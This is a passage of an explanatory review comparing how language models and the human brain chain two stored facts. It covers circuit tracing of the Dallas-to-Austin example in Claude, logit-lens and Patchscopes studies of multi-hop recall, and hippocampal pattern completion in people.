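# Multi-step recall and planning in language models and in the human brain: what the comparison shows

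## What is being compared, and what would count as a match?

Multi-step recall means using one stored item to retrieve another. Planning here means preparing a later word or action before producing the earlier ones. People do both, and large language models appear to as well. These models are the neural networks behind chatbots, and they are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Mechanistic interpretability examines the inner workings of neural networks to find the computations that produce their behaviour, and cognitive neuroscience relates brain activity to memory, thought and speech.

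The comparison relies mostly on two small cases. In one, a language model receives the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and continues with "Austin". The prompt never mentions Texas, but the obvious way to reach the answer is to identify Texas first. In the other, a volunteer learns that picture A goes with picture B, and later that B goes with C. The experimenter then asks what goes with A. The volunteer has never seen A and C together, but can usually work out that the answer is C. Both are cases of two-hop recall, which needs two stored facts in sequence. Texas and B are the intermediates, the unstated items that link cue to answer (papers on models usually say "bridge entity").

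Neither answer proves that the intermediate was used. A model's training data may have contained so many sentences about Dallas, Texas and Austin that "Dallas" and "capital" are enough to produce "Austin". While studying B with C, the volunteer may have thought of A and stored a direct link from A to C.

The cases also differ in the kind of memory they draw on. Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, which is memory for particular events in one's own past, from semantic memory, which is general knowledge that doesn't depend on remembering when one learned it. Few people who know that Dallas is in Texas remember learning it, whereas volunteers learned the pairing of A with B in a laboratory an hour or a day earlier. Most human experiments on chaining test newly learned episodes of this sort, while most experiments on models test facts that recurred throughout training and are stored in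 the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A difference in results could therefore come from the kind of memory rather than the kind of system. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, ask first that model and participants perform functionally equivalent tasks, which is difficult here. One can put the A–B and B–C pairs into a model's prompt, but then the model can still access them while it answers, whereas the volunteer can no longer see the pictures.

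### From prompt to next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers, a vector. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, give the standard layer as two additions. Leaving out some rescaling, with h for the residual stream:

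h′ = h + Attention(h)

h(next layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, the model computes a "query", a "key" and a "value" vector. The better a position's query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the model copies to that position. In text-generating models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the position's vector into a much larger space, applies a simple nonlinear function and projects the result back. Roughly speaking, MLP layers transform the information that attention moves, and they often retrieve stored facts.

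The last token of the Dallas prompt is "is", and the model predicts the next word from the residual stream at that position. The initial vector for "is" contains nothing about Dallas or capitals, so attention has to bring that information over from earlier positions. If the model takes the obvious route, the MLP layers also have to supply Texas and then Austin. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again for the next.

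Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and every component's output. This makes it easier to work out what each component contributed. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps can follow one another before the model produces a token. Steps that happen within the layers are called latent reasoning. A model can get around the limit by writing its intermediate results as text and reading them back, which is called chain of thought.

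### Features, circuits and the difference between present and used

Looking for "Texas" in a single artificial neuron mostly fails, because individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction or a sparse unit in the model's activity that stands for a recognisable concept. The common working assumption is that the activity at any moment is approximately a weighted sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together produce some behaviour.

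Later sections refer repeatedly to the method for finding circuits described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of a model's MLP layers using sparsely active features, then substitute it for those layers. For a given prompt, they keep the original model's attention patterns fixed and add correction terms so that the output matches the original exactly. With those parts fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection. The result is an attribution graph, with features as nodes and influences as edges. Even for a short prompt, an unedited graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. People then group and label what remains.

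An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. To test it, they suppress a group of features in the original model, or inject another group, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. When they replaced the Texas features with California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, the model answered "Sacramento".

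Without intervening on a model, researchers can only decode its internal activity, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from that activity. For example, a probe might show from the activity at "Dallas" that the city has more than a million inhabitants. This would mean that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to find the state capital, and presumably it doesn't. A probe that reads "Texas" likewise leaves open whether the model uses that information until someone changes the Texas representation and checks the effect on the answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) states as a general rule that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. Interventions are also limited, because they can establish one causal path without ruling out parallel ones.

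### Recording from people

Two parts of the brain, the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, come up throughout the human evidence. The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in the inner side of each temporal lobe. It is essential for forming new episodic memories. After a surgeon removed much of it from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain in 1953, Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new events, though he kept much of what he had known before. The prefrontal cortex is the front part of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead. Neuroscientists associate it with holding a goal in mind, choosing among competing memories and putting actions in order.

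The methods for observing these regions trade spatial resolution against temporal resolution. The figures below come from two reviews, *Linguistics and human brain* and *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026), except the neuron count for the larger electrodes, which comes from *Simultaneous invasive and non-invasive recordings in humans*.

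| Method | What it registers | Detail in space | Detail in time | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity | Millimetres | Seconds | Volunteers |
| MEG (magnetoencephalography) | Magnetic fields outside the head, from many neurons active in step | Just under a centimetre | Milliseconds | Volunteers |
| Intracranial electrodes | Summed electrical activity of thousands to hundreds of thousands of neurons | About 3–5 mm of tissue | Under a millisecond | Patients, mostly with epilepsy |
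| Microwires and microelectrodes | Firing of individual neurons | Single cells | Under a millisecond | Some of the same patients |

Each method of recording brain activity has limits for studying two-hop recall. The fMRI signal peaks six to eight seconds after the neurons fire, so if a volunteer recovers B and then C within a second, the two responses merge. fMRI can show that the pattern for B was active during the question, but it can hardly show that B came before C. MEG is fast enough to separate the two, but it is largely insensitive to deep structures such as the hippocampus, which is the structure of most interest. Electrodes inside the brain are fast enough and can record from deep structures, but surgeons implant them in people with drug-resistant epilepsy and choose the sites to find the source of the seizures. Coverage is sparse and differs from patient to patient, and disease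 may have altered the tissue.

Single-neuron recordings have found the closest thing in the brain to a language model's features. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) compares a model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge with neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, the region that includes the hippocampus, that respond selectively to Jennifer Aniston or to the Sydney Opera House. The feature and the neurons are alike in what makes them respond, but the two fields are not equally able to show what the rest of the system does with that response.

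Every method in the table is purely observational. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on interference techniques, researchers usually first find activity that changes along with behaviour, and then have to interfere with the region to confirm a cause. There are few ways to do this in people. Brain damage is the oldest source of evidence, and *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* recommends returning to it because functional imaging leaves a "causality gap". But injuries do not follow anatomical boundaries. *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions* recounts that when later researchers took high-resolution scans of the brains Paul Broca had used in the nineteenth century to locate speech, they found damage that was larger and lay further towards the midline than he had described. Surgeons can also pass current through implanted electrodes, but again only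 in patients. Magnetic stimulation from outside the skull works in healthy volunteers, though Hobot, Klincewicz and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research*, conclude that repetitive stimulation does not by itself justify strong claims about what the targeted structure causes.

Interventions on the human brain are less specific than those on models, as well as rarer. A lesion or a pulse of current disturbs whatever a region is doing, without replacing one content with another. The Texas-for-California swap changed which U.S. state the model's computation passed through and left the rest of the question unchanged. No technique now used in humans can do the equivalent, which would be to replace the neural pattern for B with the pattern for some other picture while the volunteer thinks about A. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How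 Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, begin by imagining a science of mind in which researchers can freely record and alter any activity in the brain. They observe that researchers already have that access to artificial networks, limited only by computing resources.

### Three levels and four tests

Most of this debate uses vocabulary from the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr (1982) argued that a machine that processes information needs explaining at three levels. The top level is the problem, which covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The middle level is the algorithm and the representations it works on. The bottom level is the physical implementation. Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. The problem is addition, because addition has the properties a bill should have (the order of the items makes no difference, and returning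 an item cancels its price). The algorithm might be to add the rightmost digits and carry. The implementation might be wires and transistors, or a child with a pencil, who may well be following the same algorithm.

Brains and transformers clearly differ at the level of implementation. At the level of the problem, a match is easy to find. "Find the state, then find its capital" sounds like a mechanism, but it can also simply specify which answer is correct, in which case any system that answers correctly satisfies it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the same point about human reasoning, arguing that behaviour that fits a set of symbolic rules may show only that the rules describe the problem well. The interesting claims concern the middle level, the method used to reach the answer, and good performance is a poor guide to it. Sharkey and colleagues cite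 a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). A person would add and carry, but the network used a method built from Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only afterwards.

Researchers disagree about how much similarity to expect at the middle level. Resnik, a critic of an earlier article about language models and linguistics, compares the models to boxes built by aliens and asks why anyone would expect their mechanisms to correspond to ours. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to the article's commentators, accepts the thought experiment but rejects the intuition that we could learn nothing from alien machinery. Pointing to resemblances can't settle the dispute, because there is no agreed standard for which ones count. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) finds that when a model's activity predicts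 brain activity during language processing, no criterion yet separates a true correspondence of mechanism from a superficial correlation.

Four tests will have to do instead. Applied to a claimed match between a model and people, they are:

1. The error test. Do both succeed on the same items and go wrong in the same way?
2. The intermediate test. Does the same intermediate appear in the activity of both on the way to the answer?
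3. The intervention test. Does changing the intermediate change the answer as the proposed algorithm predicts?
4. The rival test. Would the match break down for a system that used a different algorithm?

The error test relies on Marr's observation that "different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits. Marr and Tomaso Poggio had learned this from their own work. Their first algorithm for computing depth from the two eyes' images solved the right problem, but experiments on human perception then showed that the brain does not use it. Averages are of little help in this test because, as Shah and colleagues note, a model can fit human data well overall and still miss the contrast that the experiment was designed to reveal. For two-hop recall, the informative items are those on which a person or a model knows both single facts but fails to combine them.

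The intermediate test uses decoding, and it can be applied to people and models on nearly equal terms. A match requires that, in both, something specific to the intermediate (B), and not merely to the cue or the answer, becomes active in between. The pattern for B in a hippocampus does not have to look like a vector in a transformer.

The intervention test has an exact form. Write the proposed algorithm as a small causal model H with two steps, S = state(city) and answer = capital(S). Let L be the network. Geiger and colleagues require a translation τ from states of L to states of H, and a translation ω from interventions on L to interventions on H, such that for every permitted intervention i

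τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

For a match, altering the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the two-step algorithm, H. Setting S to California in H gives Sacramento, so putting the California features into the network should also give Sacramento. Most such experiments are interchange interventions, in which researchers set an internal variable to the value it would have had for a different input, such as a prompt about Oakland. For humans, we will mostly have no results from this test, or only partial evidence from lesions and stimulation.

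The rival test therefore matters a great deal. Serre and Pavlick point out that Ptolemy's epicycles predicted the motions of the planets well even though his account of the heavens was false. They also describe a recent network that learned to predict simulated orbits with high accuracy but failed on related physics tasks, which suggests that it had not recovered Newton's laws. Shah and colleagues accordingly want every fit between a model and people compared with the fit of other models, altered versions of the same model and simple statistical baselines. Two-hop recall already has rival explanations. A list that paired every city directly with its state capital would answer "Austin", and a volunteer who linked A directly to C during study would choose C, so a correct answer alone is not evidence that either system used the intermediate step.

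## How does a language model answer a question that needs two remembered facts?

Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku could answer "Austin" by first recalling that Dallas is in Texas, or by using a direct link between Dallas and Austin memorised in training. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both in the same computation.

### The Dallas circuit

The substitute network they traced had 30 million features. They labelled the important ones by looking at the texts that activate them, then grouped similar ones. Some groups stand for something in the prompt, such as "Dallas" or "capital", or for something the model has inferred from it, such as "Texas". Others are easier to describe by their effect on the output. The "say a capital" features make the names of capital cities in general more likely, while the "say Austin" features make "Austin" in particular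 more likely.

In the attribution graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, and the capital features activate the "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features then both activate "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut, an edge that runs directly from Dallas to "say Austin".

To check the graph against Claude itself, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time by setting its activity to a negative multiple of its usual value. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened too, but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital features, "say a capital" and "say Austin" weakened, but Texas hardly changed. When they suppressed "say a capital" itself, the model produced words that weren't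 capitals. So the Dallas branch determines which place the answer belongs to, and the capital branch determines what kind of word comes next.

To change the answer to "Sacramento", the researchers swapped in California features from a prompt about Oakland. The graph for that prompt matched the Dallas graph, with California in place of Texas. The researchers also tried places that are not U.S. states. Some of those swaps needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because such places fit less naturally into a circuit that was handling a state.

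The swap is strong evidence that a language model can do literal two-hop recall, because the answer changed with the intermediate fact while the prompt stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about how much the model normally relies on that path. The experimenters drove the Texas features below zero and pushed the California features up, which could make the two-step path outweigh a shortcut that ordinarily contributes a good deal to "Austin". One could measure the shortcut's share by removing only the Texas features, by no more than their natural strength, and checking how much of the probability of "Austin" remained.

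The Dallas example was also hand-picked. Attribution graphs gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they offer their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not that it is common. Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* describes public tools that others can now use to look for it elsewhere. The company has already used them to study multi-step reasoning in two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Swapping an intermediate concept also works in the J-space, a set of representations that stand for words a model is poised to produce.

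### A cruder test on many more questions

A year before the Dallas result, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues studied how common such chains are (*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, 2024). They wrote 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types and ran them on versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate is Stevie Wonder.

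They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at a middle layer into word probabilities as if it had come from the last layer. They applied it at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and took the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" as a recall score. If the model performs the first hop, that score should be higher for this prompt than for one that mentions the singer of "Thriller". At the best layer, it was higher for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance. When the comparison prompt changed the relation instead of the song ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"), the figures were 63% and 76%.

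To test the second hop, the researchers nudged the residual stream very slightly in the direction that raises the recall score fastest, then checked whether the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did in 64% of cases for the smallest model, 65% for the middle one and 61% for the largest, compared with 50% for a randomly initialised network. Unlike the first hop, the second did not improve with model size.

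Both tests came out positive on up to 46% of prompts in the smallest model when the song was changed, and on 38% when the relation was changed. The researchers compare this with the 25% expected from two coin tosses. A better baseline is the rate expected if the two hops were independent. If 71% of prompts pass one test and 64% pass the other, about 45% (0.71 × 0.64) would pass both. That is almost the same as the observed 46%, so on average, a prompt that showed the first hop was apparently no more likely to show the second.

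The results behind this average varied widely by type of question. When the question identified a country by its national anthem and asked for its president, both hops showed up clearly in all three models. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types passed a stricter threshold of 64% for both hops together. Yang and colleagues think their method may miss chains, since it follows one pathway through one layer at a time. But it also counts any increase in the right direction, however small, so a positive result doesn't mean that the chain contributed much to the model's answer.

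### Where the hops happen, and why they can come too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layers where each hop happens. Their running example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate answer is John Lennon and the final answer is Yoko Ono. They started with 82,020 questions and six open models, and tried to remove questions a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, if a model produced "Yoko Ono" for "The spouse of the performer is" or for "The spouse of Imagine is", they dropped the question for that model. They then compared the questions each model got right with those it got wrong even though it could answer each half separately.

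The researchers decoded the vectors with Patchscopes, a method in which the model describes one of its own internal vectors. They copy the vector from the original run into a second prompt, which lists names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ends in a placeholder. If the model fills the placeholder with a description of John Lennon, the vector carried information about Lennon. The logit lens often misses such information in early layers.

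The results fit a simple chain. At the word "Imagine", the researchers could decode the intermediate in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly, and mostly in early layers. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the intermediate first appeared around layer 8 on questions the model got right. The answer appeared later, around layer 17, at the last word of the prompt. In between, information has to travel from "Imagine" to the last word. To detect this transfer, the researchers blocked attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and also looked for the intermediate arriving at the last word. At least one of these methods detected the transfer in at least 78% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar order in a trained model, with the intermediate readable by layer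 5, before the second hop begins.

This order creates a difficulty that people don't obviously share, because particular layers store particular facts and the model passes through each layer only once per token. If the model identifies "John Lennon" only at layer 20, and the layers that can supply Lennon's spouse come earlier, it can't retrieve the second fact even though it stores it.

Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They copied the residual stream from a late layer into an earlier layer at the same position and ran the model from there. This let the earlier layers process a result that had originally come too late for them. For between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position, some choice of layers produced the right one. That is a large share, but the criterion was generous. A 32-layer model offers 496 pairs of a later and an earlier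 layer, and a question counted if any one pair worked. Some of the corrections may be luck, and nobody could have picked the right pair without knowing the answer. Still, the experiment shows that the model often had the knowledge but failed to use it in time.

The timing data partly support this. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it didn't. In the failures, information also moved to the last position earlier, at layer 7.5 instead of 10.2, which would mean that it moved before the first hop was complete. But the criteria for detecting a transfer differed slightly between the two groups (in failures, any change in the text counted). And in Llama 2 13B and the smaller of two Pythia models, the intermediate appeared slightly earlier on the questions they got wrong.

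The model may also fail because it recalls the facts too weakly. In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) identified the neurons that contributed most to each fact when they asked the model for that fact alone. These neurons were about 8–13% less active when the fact was part of a two-hop question. Amplifying the neurons for both facts corrected 31–38% of the wrong answers in three models, and switching them off made 64–92% of the right answers wrong.

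The second-hop figures are hard to interpret because those neurons were chosen for promoting the second hop's answer, which is also the final answer. Amplifying them should therefore help whatever route the model takes. The neurons for the first fact provide a better test. Amplifying them alone corrected 18% of errors in Mistral-7B and 21% in Llama 3 8B, compared with 3% and 1% for random neurons. In Llama 2 7B, they corrected 20% and random neurons corrected 18%, so the effect there was barely specific to the first fact.

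### When the answer appears before the intermediate

Most of this work used two-hop questions. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the Patchscopes measurements on questions with up to four hops, using Llama 3 8B and the older GPT-J. They were testing what they call the hop-aligned circuit hypothesis, that a model resolves the first hop in one group of layers, the second in a later group, and so on. If the hypothesis is right, no answer should be decodable in an earlier layer than the intermediate answers it depends on.

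They kept questions for which the model knew every fact and also got the whole question right, and noted the earliest layer at which each item was decodable. The averages for Llama 3 8B, before any filtering of noisy output, were these:

| Hops in the question | First intermediate, at the subject's name | Final answer, at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | layer 4.6 | layer 10.1 |
| 3 | layer 4.1 | layer 4.6 |
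| 4 | layer 5.6 | layer 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the intermediate appears before the answer, as expected. On three-hop questions, the answer appears almost as early as the first intermediate and well before the second (layer 7.4). On four-hop questions, it appears before both. At the last word alone, the order on four-hop questions is fully reversed, with the answer appearing at layer 4.2, the third intermediate at 6.1, the second at 13.2, and the first at 19.4.

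The effect is less clear in GPT-J, for which only 42 four-hop questions were left. On those questions, at the subject's name, the answer still appeared later than the first intermediate (layer 9.5 against 5.4), but at the last word the items again appeared in reverse order.

Earlier data contained a hint of this. In three of the six models that Biran and colleagues tested, the answer became decodable at the last word slightly before the intermediate did. This is consistent with a chain, since the intermediate had already appeared at "Imagine" several layers earlier. But it suggests that the model can start working out the answer at the last word before Lennon is represented there.

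Liu and colleagues propose that recall is broad and probabilistic. In their account, early MLP layers make many related items more likely at once, including items several hops away. They call this vertical recall when it happens across layers at the subject's name, and horizontal recall when it happens across the text, so that by the last word the accumulated context can suggest an answer directly. Attention in the deeper layers then selects the item that fits the question. In their view, an orderly chain is the most probable of several overlapping routes, and it looks like the whole mechanism only when the questions are short.

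Training might produce this because it rewards a model for predicting what comes after the last word, whether or not the model has worked out the intermediate facts first. If a long question ends by asking for a continent, there are few possible answers, and a loose association with the subject may favour the right one by layer 4.

But a decodable answer need not be one that the model uses. The researchers therefore added random noise to the subject's name, recorded the damaged activity, and copied pieces of it one at a time into a normal run. The drop in the probability of the right answer measures how much each piece mattered:

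effect = P(answer, normal run) − P(answer, normal run with one damaged piece)

In GPT-J, damage to the early layers at the last few words did more harm than damage at the subject's name, and the harm grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, damage at the last few words did much less harm. So the early guess appears to drive the answer mainly in a weak model on hard questions.

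The measurement can also mislead, because Patchscopes gets several attempts at every layer and the earliest success counts, which gives a common name many chances to turn up early by accident. The researchers filtered out noisy results to guard against this, and the four-hop inversion in Llama 3 8B remained under every version of the filter. A second weakness matters more for the interpretation. Requiring that a model know every fact doesn't exclude questions it answers by a shortcut. If the sample mixes chains with shortcuts, some answers would appear early even if no single computation ran out of order. The study doesn't overturn the Dallas result, since two-hop questions showed no inversion, but it makes it unsafe to assume that the two-step circuit extends to longer questions.

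### Chaining, memorised shortcuts and added cues

A model could arrive at "Austin" in at least three ways. It could chain, so that Dallas affects the answer only by way of Texas. It could have memorised the combination of Dallas and "state capital" together with its answer, as a single fact. Or it could add up partial cues. Dallas makes Austin, Houston and other things Texan more likely, "capital" makes Austin, Sacramento and Paris more likely, and only Austin gets a boost from both. In that case the score of a candidate word y is roughly

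score(y) = boost from "Dallas" + boost from "capital"

and no part of the model has to represent Texas.

The evidence that models recall facts by adding separate contributions is strongest for single facts. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mostly in Pythia-2.8b. Because the final vector is a sum and its conversion into word scores is nearly linear, they could calculate how much each component adds to each word's score. They did this for attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention layer. Some heads used mainly the subject and raised the scores of Italy and Rome. Others used mainly the relation and raised the scores of Italy, Spain and other countries, whatever the subject was. Added together, these contributions could produce the right answer, though many of the components could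 not have done so alone. The subject heads also raised the scores of irrelevant words, such as "basketball" after a prompt that asked for Michael Jordan's country.

The Dallas circuit also works partly this way. The model still named capitals when the Dallas features were suppressed, but named something other than a capital when "say a capital" was suppressed, as expected if the effects of the two branches add. The second hop of a real chain may thus be a sum in which Texas supplies one cue and "capital" the other. A chain still differs from merely adding cues because the model first derives Texas from Dallas, and the identity of the state then determines the answer.

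That is why the swap is the best test for chaining. Two further tests help to tell the other routes apart, though less cleanly.

| Test | Chaining | Memorised shortcut | Added cues, without Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace Texas with California inside the model | "Sacramento" | "Austin" | "Austin" |
| Remove the Dallas cue, the capital cue, then both | Dallas matters through Texas | The combination matters more than the two parts summed | Each part has its own effect, and the effects sum |
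| Shorten the question to "the capital of Dallas" | Often fails | Often still "Austin" | Often still "Austin" |

The table describes pure cases, but evidence from Claude indicates that a single answer can mix them. For a mixed answer, a swap at natural strength would shift the probabilities part of the way from Austin to Sacramento, and the size of the shift would indicate how much the answer depends on the chain. Biran and colleagues used the shortened question as a filter because it is the easiest test to run on thousands of items. It can also discard real chains, because a model asked for "the capital of Dallas" may infer that the state's capital is the intended answer.

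Questions on which the routes give different answers would be useful as well. For example, the name "Kansas City, Missouri" and the word "capital" favour Topeka, the capital of Kansas, but a correct chain goes through Missouri to Jefferson City. The answer "Jefferson City" would be hard to explain by added cues. "Topeka" would be less conclusive, since a model that chained could also give that answer if it mistakenly placed the city in Kansas at the first hop.

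Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found both chained and direct processing in one model. They gave Llama 3 3B ten worked examples of a task and then a new item, and used the logit lens to look for the intermediate answer on questions the model got right. When the task was to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared before the Spanish word in nearly every case. For example, given "bogus", the model produced a signal for "authentic" before "auténtico". When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the logit lens almost never showed any sign of the director. Across the twelve tasks they analysed, 82% of examples had either a strong signal for the intermediate answer or almost none.

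They also found that the model's route correlates with a property of the task. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the model's initial representation of the item gives approximately its representation of the answer, so a single addition can replace both hops. The better this approximation fitted a task, the weaker the signal for the intermediate (r² = 0.65, meaning that one accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the other). This is a correlation across a dozen tasks, and a decoder can miss an intermediate that is present, though a second decoding method and an intervention gave similar results. Khandelwal and Pavlick also never named the relation in their prompts, because a question that mentions "the director of" a film might well push the model towards chaining.

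Accuracy was a poor indicator of whether a model used the intermediate answer. How strongly the model represented that answer explained only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy between tasks, so a model that skips it can do about as well as one that represents it, at least on facts that were common in training.

### Newer models and questions without shortcuts

Tests of a model's internals are slow, and outsiders can't run them on closed models. Researchers can instead write questions that are very unlikely to have a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) leaves out any question whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) uses invented facts, and reports that models fail to combine two of them but can combine one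 with a fact learned earlier.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, combined real facts in ways that hardly anyone would write down. One example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. Guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. On two-hop questions, GPT-4 got 9.7% right, Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% on three-hop questions, and every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's figures are somewhat uncertain because its reasoning mode can't be switched off. Greenblatt had to work around this, counting any response with visible reasoning as wrong.

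These scores come from models from 2025 and earlier, but they are enough to show that the older pessimism is out of date. No memorised pair or loose association connects Tesla with radon, so a model that reliably answers such questions must first have found the linking number in some form. Small models are still poor at this even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and gave them three birth years, three statements each saying that two people were born in the same year, and a question with three possible answers. None of the models reliably beat guessing. But when Greenblatt put complete tables of the facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on questions with two or three hops.

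Part of the improvement came from placing the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. The numbers contain no information about the question, and they add no layers, so they don't extend the longest possible sequence of internal steps. They do add positions at which the model can look things up in parallel. The numbers should not have helped if every failure came from running out of layers, as the back-patching results might suggest.

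## How do people retrieve one memory through another?

Psychologists mostly study two-hop recall in people with the A–B–C task, which they call associative inference. *The effects of episodic context on memory integration* (Liu, Johansson and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday example. You meet a colleague and her daughter in the park, and remember that last week the same girl was playing there with a man. The girl is the intermediate that lets you infer that the colleague and the man are connected, though you have never seen them together.

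Psychologists have two main accounts of when people make this link. People may store the two events as separate memories and connect them only when a question requires it. Alternatively, the second event may remind them of the first as it happens, and they store the link then, a process called integrative encoding. Both accounts rely on pattern completion, the recovery of a whole memory from part of it.

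### Recovering a whole memory from a part

In *Evidence for holistic episodic recollection via hippocampal pattern completion*, Horner, Bisby and colleagues (2015) define pattern completion as retrieving every element of an event from just one of them. For instance, thinking of a place brings back both the person you met there and the object they gave you. They distinguish this from retrieving a semantic association, such as that between Marilyn Monroe and New York City.

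The standard explanation relies on the wiring of the hippocampus, which Singh and Schapiro (2026) review in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*. Signals arrive from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring area that connects the hippocampus with the rest of the cortex. Many go first to the dentate gyrus, where only 1–2% of cells fire at a time. Two similar experiences therefore activate largely different cells, which keeps their memories apart (pattern separation). In the next region, CA3, many cells connect to one another, and those that fire together during an experience strengthen their connections, sometimes after a single exposure. If a cue later activates some of these cells, they excite the others until the whole group is active. CA3 passes the result to CA1, which sends it back to the entorhinal cortex.

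Horner and colleagues looked for this process in 26 volunteers, who learned "events" made up of a place, a famous person and an object or animal. The volunteers saw two elements at a time, covering every possible pair for some events and only a chain of overlapping pairs for others. In the scanner, they recalled one element from another, such as the object from the person. If they had learned every pair, the brain area that responds to places also became more active, although nobody had asked about the place. Volunteers who showed a larger effect also had a stronger response in the hippocampus. *Holistic Recollection via Pattern Completion Involves Hippocampal Subfield CA3* traces a similar correlation to CA3, though at a lenient statistical threshold.

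When the volunteers had learned only a chain of pairs, the extra element did not come back in this way. So pattern completion doesn't automatically run from A through B to C whenever someone thinks of A. People can still connect A to C when a task requires it. Ikhsan, Bisby and colleagues (2020), in *EPS mid-career prize 2018*, taught volunteers the chain A–B, B–C, C–D and then tested them on the pairs they had never seen. Accuracy on A–C rose and fell with the product of accuracy on A–B and B–C, but not with accuracy on C–D. This would be expected if activity spreads from A to B and then to C, and a simple network of associations reproduced the result. But the result doesn't show whether people linked A to C during study or at the test, because either way they would have needed to learn both pairs.

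### The same inference by chaining and by integration

Pattern separation keeps memories apart, which seems to make them harder to combine. Kumaran and McClelland (2012), in *Generalization Through the Recurrent Interaction of Episodic Memories*, propose that the memories stay separate and that the hippocampal system combines them by feeding its output back in as input. Their model, REMERGE, has one layer of units for single items and another for studied pairs. An item excites every pair it belongs to, a pair excites both its items, and the pairs compete with one another.

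Suppose someone has studied A–B, B–C, D–E and E–F, and has to say whether A goes with C or F. Let nᵢ be the summed activity of the two items in pair i. A simplified version of REMERGE's rule for the pairs is

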